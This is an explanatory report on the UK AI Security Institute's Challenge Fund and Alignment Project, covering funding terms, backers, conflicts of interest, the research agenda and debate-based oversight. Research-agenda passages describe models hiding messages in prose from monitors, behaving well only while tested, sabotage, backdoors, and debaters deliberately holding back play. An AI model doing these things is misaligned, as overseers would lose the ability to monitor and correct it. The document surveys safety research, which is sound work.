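Under the original terms, the institute normally paid only after the grantee had finished the project and the institute had approved the final report. It could agree to part-payments in individual cases.

Suppose a small non-profit wins £150,000 for a six-month project that costs £25,000 a month, mostly in salaries. (The monthly costs and the interest rate below are invented.) It has to find the full £150,000 before it receives anything, and then wait while the institute reads the report. If approval takes a month and the non-profit borrows the money at 10% a year, the interest comes to about £4,400. Getting the loan and repaying it are bigger problems than the interest, which is only 3% of the grant. Most small charities have few assets to borrow against, and if the institute rejected the report, the non-profit would have no grant to repay the £150,000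 it had borrowed. A large university can cover the salaries from its other income while it waits.

The rule thus favoured large institutions, although the programme was supposed to be open to small ones, and applicants evidently told the institute so. About three months after the launch, AISI announced that it would instead pay monthly in arrears, which it said was meant to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations. If each payment arrives a month after the bill, the non-profit in the example is never more than £50,000 out of pocket. A dispute over a report would also put one or two months' spending at risk rather than six. In exceptional circumstances, the institute would consider making one advance payment, which could cover the first month.

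In the same update, the institute also published guidance on eligible costs, because applicants had found the budgets confusing, and revised the list of priorities to match its research agenda more closely.

An organisation that had ruled itself out in March would have had to notice all this and reconsider. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, might also have put it off, because the notice listed the opportunity as suitable for small and medium-sized businesses but not for voluntary and community organisations. This was roughly the reverse of the fund's actual rules and presumably a clerical error.

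### An early deadline and no list of winners

By the time of the update, the institute had received more than 100 applications from the UK and abroad. The systemic grants had attracted about three times as many in six weeks. The payment terms may have discouraged some people, but applicants also had less reason to hurry, since the fund was supposed to stay open for about a year. TenderBase's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), a commercial listing based on the March notice, gives the deadline as 31 March 2026.

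The fund closed eight months earlier than that, on 1 August 2025. Contracts Finder's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), a second notice published on 3 July, gave this deadline, and the March notice now shows the same date. Anyone who learned of the change from the July notice had about four weeks to apply.

The institute doesn't seem to have explained the decision. It may have had enough applications. Even if the first 100 applicants had each asked for the minimum of £50,000, their requests would have added up to the whole £5 million budget. The Alignment Project is another likely reason. On 30 July, two days before the deadline, the institute published the first version of *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a guide for applicants to the new programme. The programme offered up to £1 million per project and covered alignment and control, two of the Challenge Fund's four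 priorities. One question in the guide was whether unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants could reuse their applications.

When the fund opened, the government said it would announce the successful projects within 12 weeks, which meant by 28 May. There appears to be no such announcement, and no public figure for the number of grants or the total spent. The two procurement notices, both last edited in October 2025, list no awards. They mark the opportunity as closed, which on Contracts Finder can mean either that a department is still considering applicants or that it received no suitable offers. They also give 1 April 2026 as both the start and end of the contract, which is probably a placeholder.

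Without a list of grantees, outsiders can't assess the fund's results. They also can't tell how the institute divided the money among the four priorities, or whether any small non-profits won grants after the payment terms improved. Some grantees may have acknowledged the fund in their papers, but that wouldn't show how many other projects there were or what became of them. The missing list matters more than it would have for the systemic grants, because outside reviewers and an independent panel had at least seen those proposals.

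## Who paid for the Alignment Project and what each partner gave

The institute sought money for the Alignment Project from outside the British government. It launched the programme on 30 July 2025 with nine partners and over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Government of Canada (2025), whose own safety institute was one of the nine, reported a total of £15.9 million. The coalition invited others to join, and on 20 February 2026 ministers announced six more partners and a new total of just over £27 million.

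### Sixteen backers, three published figures

The official lists run all the backers together. The table sorts them by type and shows what each has publicly said it would give.

| Type | Backer | Joined | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | The institute (DSIT) | July 2025 | No figure |
| | UKRI | July 2025 | No figure |
| | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | July 2025 | No figure |
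| | Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | July 2025 | Up to C$1 million (about £550,000) between them |
| | Australian AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | No figure |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| | Anthropic | July 2025 | No figure |
| | OpenAI | February 2026 | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
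| | Microsoft | February 2026 | No figure |
| Philanthropies | Schmidt Sciences | July 2025 | No figure |
| | Halcyon Futures | July 2025 | No figure |
| | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | February 2026 | No figure |
| | Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | No figure |
| Investors | Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | No figure |
| | Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | No figure |

Some of these partners may have given little or no money of their own. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer OpenAI's grant, which may be the main reason Renaissance is on the list. Anthropic's contribution may be in kind, since Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a news report from the week of the launch, says that both AWS and Anthropic are supplying computing resources.

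At the launch, most partners explained why they had joined but did not say how much they were contributing. Nora Ammann of ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, hoped for mathematically rigorous assurances about advanced AI. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted to attract talented people from other fields. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought it was urgent to better understand how AI systems work as they become more intelligent.

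The February increase is just as hard to break down by partner. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the winners, puts the new money at £12 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of it. The other £6.4 million presumably came from Microsoft and the other new partners, although the founding partners may have added some too.

It is therefore impossible to work out what share the UK government paid. In its answers to applicants' questions, AISI said the project was ultimately funded by a coalition led by the institute, which DSIT funds. By the published figures, Canada and OpenAI account for about £6.2 million, so the British public bodies can't have provided more than about £20.9 million, or 77% of the total. If the total also includes £5 million of AWS credits, the maximum is 59%. The true share is probably well below that, because nine other backers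 from outside the UK government presumably gave something.

It is unclear whether the total includes the credits. The institute told applicants in August 2025 that it had £15 million to distribute to research proposals, which suggests that this was cash and the credits were separate. But the Canadian government described the £15.9 million as an investment by a coalition that included AWS, which suggests that the credits were part of it.

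More has been published about the companies' contributions than about the public money in the fund. If the credits are counted, about £11 million of the fund has a published source, and OpenAI and AWS supplied 95% of that.

### Available or awarded?

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described the £27 million as the total funding available, and the UK government also called it "available" that day. But by August the institute said on the project's website that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

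The second version is possible. Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute may also have made a few more awards after February, which would explain how 60 projects became "over 60".

Still, the earlier wording is probably more accurate. In February the institute was planning a second round for that summer, which would have needed entirely new money if the first 60 projects had used up the fund. AWS also offered "up to" £5 million in credits, so the amount handed out could be lower, since a project in pure mathematics might not want any. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the most careful official description two weeks after the announcement. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, he called the project a consortium "distributing up to £27m" (Narayan, 2026).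 Whoever wrote the website text probably mistook the size of the fund for the amount awarded. Settling the matter would require knowing the size of every grant, which the institute didn't include in its announcement.

### What cash, credits and investment are worth to a researcher

Cash is the most useful form of support because it can pay for people. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, grants cover 100% of a project's eligible costs, so a university does not have to fund part of the budget itself. The money can pay for salaries, travel, software licences and a share of the rent. A theorist working with a couple of colleagues may need no other support.

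Compute credits are prepaid use of someone else's machines. If AWS gave the full £5 million and the institute divided it equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000 in credits. At an invented price of £2 an hour per AI chip, that would run eight chips continuously for about seven months. A team could fine-tune and test many small models in that time, but it couldn't train anything close to the leading ones. University groups often have to queue for a shared cluster, so for experimental work the credits may matter as much as another salary.

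The programme also offers credits for companies' APIs, which let outside software send questions to a model and get answers back. With these credits, researchers can experiment on the models people use. APIs don't normally let researchers look inside a model, so they are of limited use for studying how it works.

A pound of computing credit is worth less than a pound of cash to most researchers, because they can spend it with only one supplier. It also usually costs the supplier less than a pound to provide, because the price includes a markup. Counting £5 million of credits at face value therefore makes the fund look somewhat bigger than it is.

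Venture capital is for companies. In another invented example, an investor who puts £500,000 into a start-up that both sides value at £4.5 million would own 10% of it afterwards. The founders don't have to repay the money, but they have given up a tenth of any future profit and taken on an owner who wants the company to make one. This suits a firm that sells monitoring software for AI agents. It is no use to a mathematician at a university, and probably little use to a company that would mainly produce theorems. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a forum post, points out that the coalition's specialist investors include the Safe AI Fund, which is run by a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. No backer seems to have published a sum for this part of the programme.

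Grantees can also get advice from the institute's researchers and its network of alignment experts. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the funders decide the mix of cash, credits and expert help case by case, depending on the applicant's type of organisation and the project's equipment needs.

### One application form, several funders

Each backer of the Alignment Project keeps some control over its own money, but applicants everywhere fill in one form on DSIT's online portal and deal with the institute's staff.

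The guidance allows each funder to review applications and score them by its own criteria, in addition to the five that the institute applies to all applicants. Applicants agree to let the institute share their data with the partners and to give the partners whatever they need for background checks. A successful applicant's host organisation then signs an agreement with "the funder(s)", which could mean the institute, another backer or several at once.

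The terms can therefore differ between two projects in the same round. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly, but six to 24 months for the programme in general. Only some funders accept companies, and those that do can set additional conditions. The institute also told applicants that whether they needed permission to publish would vary by case, that investors' expectations might differ from those of government funders, and that researchers should check before sharing their results.

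Canada's contribution is the best documented. CIFAR reserved it for Canadian research in its call for applications. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four projects led from Canadian universities would each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second. CIFAR counts the projects as part of both its own research programme and the Alignment Project. The first year costs C$660,000, so a budget of C$1 million would leave enough to extend only two of the four.

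A Canadian grant is worth about £90,000, a fifth of the £450,000 each project would get if the whole fund were divided equally. The Canadian proposals were not necessarily worse; the projects may have been cheaper, or they may have drawn on a smaller budget. The example shows that at least some of the coalition's £27 million had conditions about where it could go, so the fund was not a single pool for the 60 best ideas in the world.

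Under this arrangement, CIFAR received proposals through a portal it didn't have to build, and a philanthropy without alignment specialists could rely on those at the institute. Applicants also save time because they don't have to fill out a separate form for each backer, but it's less clear whose approval they need.

### How big is £27 million?

The fund was large for its field at launch. Transformer put the £15 million at about $20 million, and calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was also its own main funder.) The comparison slightly overstates the Alignment Project's relative size, because the £15 million may include credits and would take more than a year to spend, while the Open Philanthropy figure covers a single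 year of grants.

*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, by contrast, says that £15 million didn't seem huge and was presumably less than Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI safety. Both views can be right, because technical alignment is only one part of AI safety, which also includes policy research and training programmes.

By February 2026, the fund had grown to about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, three times that 2024 figure. OpenAI called it one of the largest dedicated efforts to fund independent alignment research. No count of philanthropic alignment spending using the same method seems to exist for 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the fund grew faster than that spending.

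ARIA had already committed £59 million to a similar British programme, Safeguarded AI, which works on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. That is more than twice the Alignment Project's enlarged total.

The fund is tiny compared with the industry's own spending. The news site DIGIT called £27 million a rounding error next to the trillions going into AI development, and asked how seriously OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the British government were taking the effort. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. Its $7.5 million contribution equals about 88p for every £100,000 of that valuation. The company could clearly have afforded more, although a valuation isn't cash.

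### Taking money from the companies it tests

The institute tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies back its Alignment Project. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models. An organisation that checks a company's products would normally avoid asking that company for money, because its staff might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about a donor.

The institute was already in a weak position because it still relied on goodwill for early access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a press report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The Alignment Project meant that companies already able to withhold models could also withhold donations. All four corporate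 backers are American, and the trade publication Capacity reported the February pledges alongside questions about digital sovereignty, or how far Britain depends on foreign technology (*OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026).

Company money could also affect the research itself. A developer might prefer projects that improve its current methods to ones that could show those methods to be hopeless. Even without pressure from the company, a researcher who depends on its credits has a reason to be tactful about its models.

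The Institute still has good reasons to take the money. OpenAI's grant pays for about 12 projects, at an average of £450,000 each, and these might otherwise have had no funding. It also seems fair for companies that create a risk to help pay for research on reducing it. Companies that funded academics directly would choose the projects themselves, so having a public body distribute the money should make the research more independent.

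OpenAI also argued that outsiders are better placed to do some of this work. Its own researchers have the advantage in experiments that need the newest models and a lot of computing power. But today's dominant methods may not keep working as AI advances, and it would then help to have theorists elsewhere who had been pursuing unrelated ideas. This is a sensible reason for a company to fund work it doesn't control, although it is also the reason one would expect a donor to offer.

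The clearest safeguard is OpenAI's public assurance that its grant doesn't influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that can receive funding. The timetable supports this, since full applications were due in October 2025 and decisions in November, and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. But OpenAI could have discussed the money with the institute much earlier, and there is no public list of the projects it paid for.

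The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and it kept the advisers who helped applicants off the final assessment panel. These rules mainly deal with reviewers who might favour a particular applicant. They don't cover projects that threaten a funder's interests, and the guidance specifically allows funders to apply their own criteria. OpenAI says it stayed out of the selection. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon don't seem to have made similar public statements, and the institute doesn't appear to have published any rule separating the staff who test a company's models from those who deal with it as a donor.

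Some of the project's expert advisers, who guide its direction and research focus according to UK AISI, also have ties to AI companies. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kolter was already an adviser at the launch, more than six months before OpenAI joined. Nothing suggests that either of them chose projects to suit a company, and an advisory group without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build AI systems.

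A more serious case arose after the first awards, when Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. He would then hold positions at two of the coalition's backers. Chi Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a September 2026 letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*) and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations. Clifford's new job can't have affected the grants the coalition announced in February, but it could affect later grants involving both organisations.

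The contributions to the Alignment Project are probably too small to buy much influence over the institute's tests. In October 2026 the government allocated the institute £120 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 5% of that, and it goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's staff. A company could put far more pressure on the institute by withholding a model.

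That reassurance depends on company contributions staying small, and elsewhere in government they are growing quickly. The same October package included a new laboratory for defending against biological threats, with up to £300 million in support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share will come as credits and access to models instead of cash. The two companies could therefore provide two thirds of the laboratory's resources, and only they could replace those credits and that access.

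## The research questions the Alignment Project set

When the Alignment Project opened, the institute gave applicants a long list of unsolved problems. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* set two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them (control), and to design systems that don't attempt them (alignment). Applicants could also propose work towards either goal that matched none of the listed problems.

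### An agenda sorted by academic field

The institute sorted its problems by academic field rather than by type of danger, such as deception or sabotage. The fields ran roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and the institute advised readers to go straight to their own. An economist could find a question about contracts without learning how alignment researchers divide their subject.

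This suited the people the institute hoped to attract. In its guidance for applicants, UK AISI said that it needed experts from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who was then at the institute, took the same message to users of Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, told them that a core theme of the project was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including newcomers. (The 60 projects funded so far do span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, according to AISI.)

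In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, posted on the Alignment Forum, Hilton (2025) wrote that the institute also chose these areas because it thought the AI safety community underrated them. One reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the selection "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

The problems are sorted by field, but several belong to more than one. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, appear under both complexity theory and cryptography. A method called consistency training has almost the same description under both reinforcement learning and post-training. Someone who goes straight to one heading, as advised, may not notice that people in another field are working on the same thing.

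The amount of detail is also a poor guide to importance. The institute warned that it mostly reflected what its own staff and collaborators had worked on. They favoured debate, a method for supervising AI systems, which comes up in at least seven of the other ten areas if AI control is set aside.

### What each field could contribute

A model can in principle hide a message in ordinary prose. If a text has 80 places where either of two synonyms would fit, the model's choices can carry 80 bits, enough for a ten-letter word. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks for theoretical limits on how much a model can hide this way. People who monitor a model's written reasoning could use such a limit to work out how much they could be missing and whether rewording the text would destroy the message.

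Economists have studied a related difficulty with human employees, such as when an owner hires a shop manager without knowing everything the manager might do. Under certain assumptions, the owner's best contract pays the manager a fixed share of the takings. One assumption is that the manager can't severely harm the owner, for example through sabotage. An AI system might well be able to cause such harm, so UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* calls for research to find the best contract without that assumption. A solution would show how much usefulness a developer has to give up for a given reduction in the chance of serious harm.

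Some behaviour is too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, a tester who runs 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The danger is greater if the model misbehaves only in the rare situations where supervision is bound to fail. One task in UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* is to estimate such small probabilities without relying on random sampling. A working method would let a developer estimate how likely a rare failure is before releasing the model.

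Companies often continue to train a model after teaching it to behave safely, and the later training can undo the earlier safety training. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether anyone could prove an upper limit on how fast this happens. With such a limit, a company adapting a model to legal work, for example, would know how much training it could do before it had to repeat the safety tests.

Training also depends on people who rate a model's answers, and people make mistakes. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* proposes weighting each rating by the rater's confidence, or giving less weight to raters whose confidence poorly predicts whether they are right. If this worked, developers could get a more accurate training signal from the same people. It would help less with mistakes that most people make confidently, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* acknowledges that different judges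 tend to share biases.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and some have built simple lie detectors from its internal activity. UK AISI's *Interpretability* lists as an open question whether such techniques scale from weaker models to more capable ones. If they do, researchers can develop detectors now on models whose lies people can catch, and use them later on models that lie too well for people to notice.

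Consistency training needs no human ratings, because it rewards a model for giving answers that fit together. A model that ranks drug A above drug B, and B above C, should not rank C above A. This is fairly easy to check when the related questions are obvious. UK AISI asked in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* whether consistency on any fixed number of questions is enough to make a model consistent overall. If so, developers could train models on questions nobody can answer yet, such as which experiment to run next, although a model could still be consistently wrong.

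The other three areas are complexity theory, reinforcement learning and benchmark design, and each includes a problem about debate.

### How a weak judge can check a strong argument

In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems argue about a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone decides which one won. Training rewards the winner. If it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one, both systems should learn to tell the truth.

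*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that writes a large change to a computer program. A second system reviews the change and says that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function line by line, and the reviewer objects to one line, which relies on a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, which the human judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

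An honest opponent can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance. An opponent who knows where the mistake is can name the step, so the judge has to check only that one.

The two sides don't have to write out the whole argument. The system defending it can divide it into ten blocks of 100 steps, and the opponent chooses the faulty block. Two more divisions narrow the dispute to a single step, so the opponent makes three choices in total. An argument of a million steps would need six.

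Complexity theorists classify problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them or to check a solution. In their version of debate, the judge is a program that can run only for a short time, and human judgement is an oracle, a black box that answers one narrow question at a time. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP by reading a proposed solution. NP includes puzzles like sudoku, whose answers are easy to check even if they are hard to find. The 2018 paper showed that the same judge could settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

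### When nobody can find the mistake

Perfect players can always find a mistake in an argument because they have unlimited computing power, but real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where the mistake is. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after studies at OpenAI in which people played the debaters.

For example, suppose the dishonest side claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both sides can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But to say which one, the honest side would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

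In the 1,000-step argument, an opponent in this position has to guess three times, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time, so it reaches the false step in one of every 1,000 debates. The judge would do better by checking ten random steps without an opponent.

The institute wanted to know how common the problem is. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, it asked for a collection of debate questions on which a dishonest system can win this way. Researchers could then test whether a new set of rules defeats the tactic, instead of relying on a few cases like prime numbers.

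In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras took one approach to solving this, which is to make the debaters write out everything. An honest debater of limited power can always win under their rules. But the programming system in the example would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The two sides could no longer go straight to the point in dispute, which is the main advantage of debate.

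### Betting on where the mistake is

In prover-estimator debate, the institute's main theoretical proposal of 2025, the prover still divides the argument into pieces, but the opponent, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each piece is sound. The prover then picks a piece and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Similarly, a code reviewer who can't find a bug can point out which parts look risky and ask for more tests.

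In the 1,000-step argument, suppose the estimator calculates that exactly one of the ten blocks is faulty but cannot identify which one. It rejects the whole argument and gives each block a 90% chance of being sound. The prover picks a block and divides it into ten pieces, each given a 99% chance. After the last division, each single step is given a 99.9% chance, and a person checks the step the prover picks.

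The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either. If it always says that the final estimate is too low, it is right in 999 debates out of 1,000 and gains 0.1 points each time. In the remaining debate the step is false and the prover loses 99.9 points, which cancels all its gains. The estimator can't find the mistake, but it sets its estimates so that the prover can't profit from them on average.

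The protocol also prevents the estimator from changing its estimates partway through to hide an inconsistency. In each earlier round, it compares the estimate for a piece with the value implied by the estimator's new figures, and the prover can win points by predicting the direction of any discrepancy. The rewards grow each round, so an honest prover that eventually shows that the estimator is wrong more than recovers its earlier losses.

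### What the guarantee depends on

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win under these rules and that a dishonest one can't gain on average, but only under certain conditions. The honest prover has to know the right answer to every smaller question that might come up, which is hard in a subject where even experts are guessing.

Its argument also has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the pieces cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each piece is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

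Suppose that eight of 12 trials find that a drug works, and the prover claims that a majority do. The claim still holds if one of the favourable trials is wrong, but not if two are. If each trial has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim fails at most 20% of the time, however the errors are arranged, so ρ is 4. A chain of 12 steps that all have to be true has a ρ of 12, and with the same 5% chance of error in each step it could fail up to 60% of the time.

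By this standard, the 1,000-step argument is a poor candidate for debate. If every step is essential, ρ is 10 for each division into ten. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of divisions, so three divisions would require about 1,000 debates. That is no better than picking steps at random. If ρ were 4, about 64 debates would be needed.

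The protocol rejects unstable arguments, both true and false, because it provides no way to distinguish them. This rules out many mathematical proofs, in which one wrong line can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and save debate for messier evidence, such as scientific studies.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The published upper bound on how much more includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of pieces in each division. Dividing an argument in half gives a factor of 64, and dividing it into ten gives about a billion. The estimator may need much less than the bound allows, but the bound favours using more rounds with fewer pieces in each. The proof shows that an estimator exists but doesn't supply a usable one, because its procedure requires the right answers from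 the start and so can't be run in practice.

Training therefore has to find the estimator and bring the game to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover has committed to its best strategy given that the estimator will respond as well as possible. If all the conditions hold closely enough, the prover answers correctly with a probability of more than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. With an allowance of 1%, that probability is more than 95%. The prover's average score also shows whether training has worked, which is useful when nobody can check the answers directly.

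The new rules protect against obfuscated arguments, but they leave out counterarguments, which were the point of the original debate. UK AISI asked complexity theorists whether they could restore counterarguments without losing that protection.

### From a theorem to a safety case

To show that a particular AI system is safe to use, a developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that the system won't cause serious harm in a given setting. A theorem about debate doesn't show this by itself. In 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched a safety case based on debate.

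In outline, a developer trains a system until it is good at debating. If the debate rewards honesty, a system that debates well should be mostly honest. The developer keeps training the system while it is in use, so that it stays honest on new tasks, and uses the system only where occasional mistakes are tolerable.

It is hard to know whether a system plays well. The theorems describe an equilibrium, and UK AISI pointed out that the guarantees hold only if training gets close enough to one. A system could also deliberately hold back its best play to keep training from rewarding it and changing the system's behaviour. A debater might then see the flaw in an argument and not mention it. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, UK AISI asked researchers to find out whether this happens in practice and how to prevent it.

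A debater that plays well won't necessarily be honest, because people are the final judges. Their random mistakes may cancel out over many debates, but if most people find a certain kind of false claim convincing, a debater can learn to make claims of that kind.

A system that is honest in 99.9% of a million actions is still dishonest in 1,000. These may do little damage if they are random slips in low-stakes work. But a misaligned system might be dishonest only when it matters most, and continued training may not prevent this because it mainly limits the average number of errors. The safety case therefore doesn't cover work in which one mistake could be a disaster. Brown-Cohen, Irving and their colleagues admit that the sketch has "a lot more holes to fill".

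### Theorems or experiments?

The theorems about idealised debaters rest on so many assumptions that it is reasonable to ask why a government should pay for them instead of tests of real models.

The main argument for theory is that testing has limits. An experiment shows how a method works on today's models, but the worry is about future ones, which may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. A theorem applies to any system that meets its conditions, however capable. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, told UK AISI that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure", which roughly means that it must work against a system searching hard for loopholes. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar point about deliberate attacks. Both advise the project, so their support for its approach is to be expected, but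 cryptographers have long experience of defending systems against unknown opponents.

Theory can also keep researchers from wasting time. If an experiment with debate fails, it may be unclear whether the method is hopeless or the model was too weak. A proof that no method of a certain kind can work would settle the question for that kind.

Experiments are useful because a theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. For example, nobody knows how to prove that an ordinary argument about economic policy is stable. The institute suggested testing stability by making small changes to a debate's inputs and measuring how much the verdict changes. Theorists also use models of training that differ considerably from how companies train their systems. Studies with people revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments two years after the original theory of debate.

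The experimental evidence on debate was encouraging but limited when the institute wrote its agenda. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention studies from 2023 and 2024 in which debate showed some signs of helping judges answer standard sets of questions more accurately. But UK AISI reported that positive results beyond a minimal two-turn exchange had been hard to get, even with the leading models of the time. The studies also used rules close to the original debate rules, and according to UK AISI, nobody had tested prover-estimator debate.

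The institute therefore asked researchers in reinforcement learning to try one of the newer, probability-based protocols on existing language models, using question sets such as GPQA, which contains difficult science questions. It also suggested having people play the prover and the estimator. Developers would have a reason to try the protocol in training if it worked, and a failure might show which assumption was wrong.

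Research in 2026 has made theory look both less reliable and more useful. The main theorem about prover-estimator debate turned out to contain an error, which came from the way the first version defined stability. Three theorists from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found the error and fixed it, and they are now among the paper's authors. The corrected version, dated July 2026, looks at the chance that each piece is wrong taken by itself, whereas the original used conditional probabilities. (Some of the questions in the institute's agenda still use the old definition.)

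The mistake shows that a proof is not automatically more certain than an experiment, though a flawed experiment can be much harder to repair than a flawed proof. It took new people to find the mistake, which supports the institute's attempt to recruit more theorists.

Other theoretical work has found limits to debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed that even when a debate reaches the right verdict, a debater can use its choice of arguments to influence what else the judge learns. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) deals with whether a system can convince a judge without revealing the evidence behind its answer, as a company with trade secrets might want. It extends an impossibility result from a single prover to debate. In its idealised setting, an honest opponent with limited computing power doesn't help, because the debate reduces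 to a single prover with the same guarantees.

Both results are useful warnings, but neither shows how well debate works with real models. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper still leaves practical training experiments to future work. UK AISI said that alignment needs theory, data and engineering together, and that a theoretical protocol is useless unless someone can implement it efficiently. By that standard, the most valuable next step is probably to find out whether the arguments people care about are stable enough for an honest prover to win. Researchers could start with a subject like medicine, where they can already check the answers.

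## How the Alignment Project chose its grantees and on what terms

Researchers who found a suitable problem on the institute's list had six weeks to apply, from 30 July to 10 September 2025. Unlike the Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project had a single deadline, so the institute could compare all the proposals. It received more than 800 and funded 60.

### A proposal in 1,200 words

Applicants first confirmed that their organisation was eligible, then filled in an expression of interest. UK AISI allowed them 500 words for the problem, 500 for the planned outputs and their dates, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work and chose the research area that fitted best.

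The institute suggested that applicants use the first 500 words to explain what the problem was, why it mattered, how they would solve it and what was new about their solution. Someone already working on alignment could mention obfuscated arguments without explaining them, but an economist with an unfamiliar theorem about contracts had to explain both the theorem and its use for AI in the same space. This made the form somewhat harder for newcomers, whom the institute particularly wanted. But they didn't have to write a long proposal on a subject they were only beginning to explore, and they could apply before their university had given all its approvals.

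The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. Most PhD students therefore couldn't lead a project, although they could take part in one. AISI told independent researchers that they were welcome and that it would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the money, but it didn't explain how this fitted with the employment rule. AISI didn't let them spend the grant on setting up their own organisation.

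### Five criteria

Staff first checked each applicant's eligibility, legal registration and finances. Reviewers then judged the proposal by its relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity.

The economist's proposal would be relevant if better contracts could help prevent an AI system from causing harm, and feasible if the economist could plausibly make progress with the time and money requested. To be innovative, it had to do more than slightly improve an existing theory. Actionability required a definite output and some thought about who would use it. Capacity covered the team's experience and whether its budget was reasonable.

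AISI said that a proposal had to pass on all five criteria, so a brilliant idea couldn't make up for a weak plan, as it could if the scores were added up. This may also have been awkward for theorists, because applicants were supposed to consider industry or regulatory needs. A proof that a method of supervision can never work would be very useful to other researchers, but it is hard to describe in those terms.

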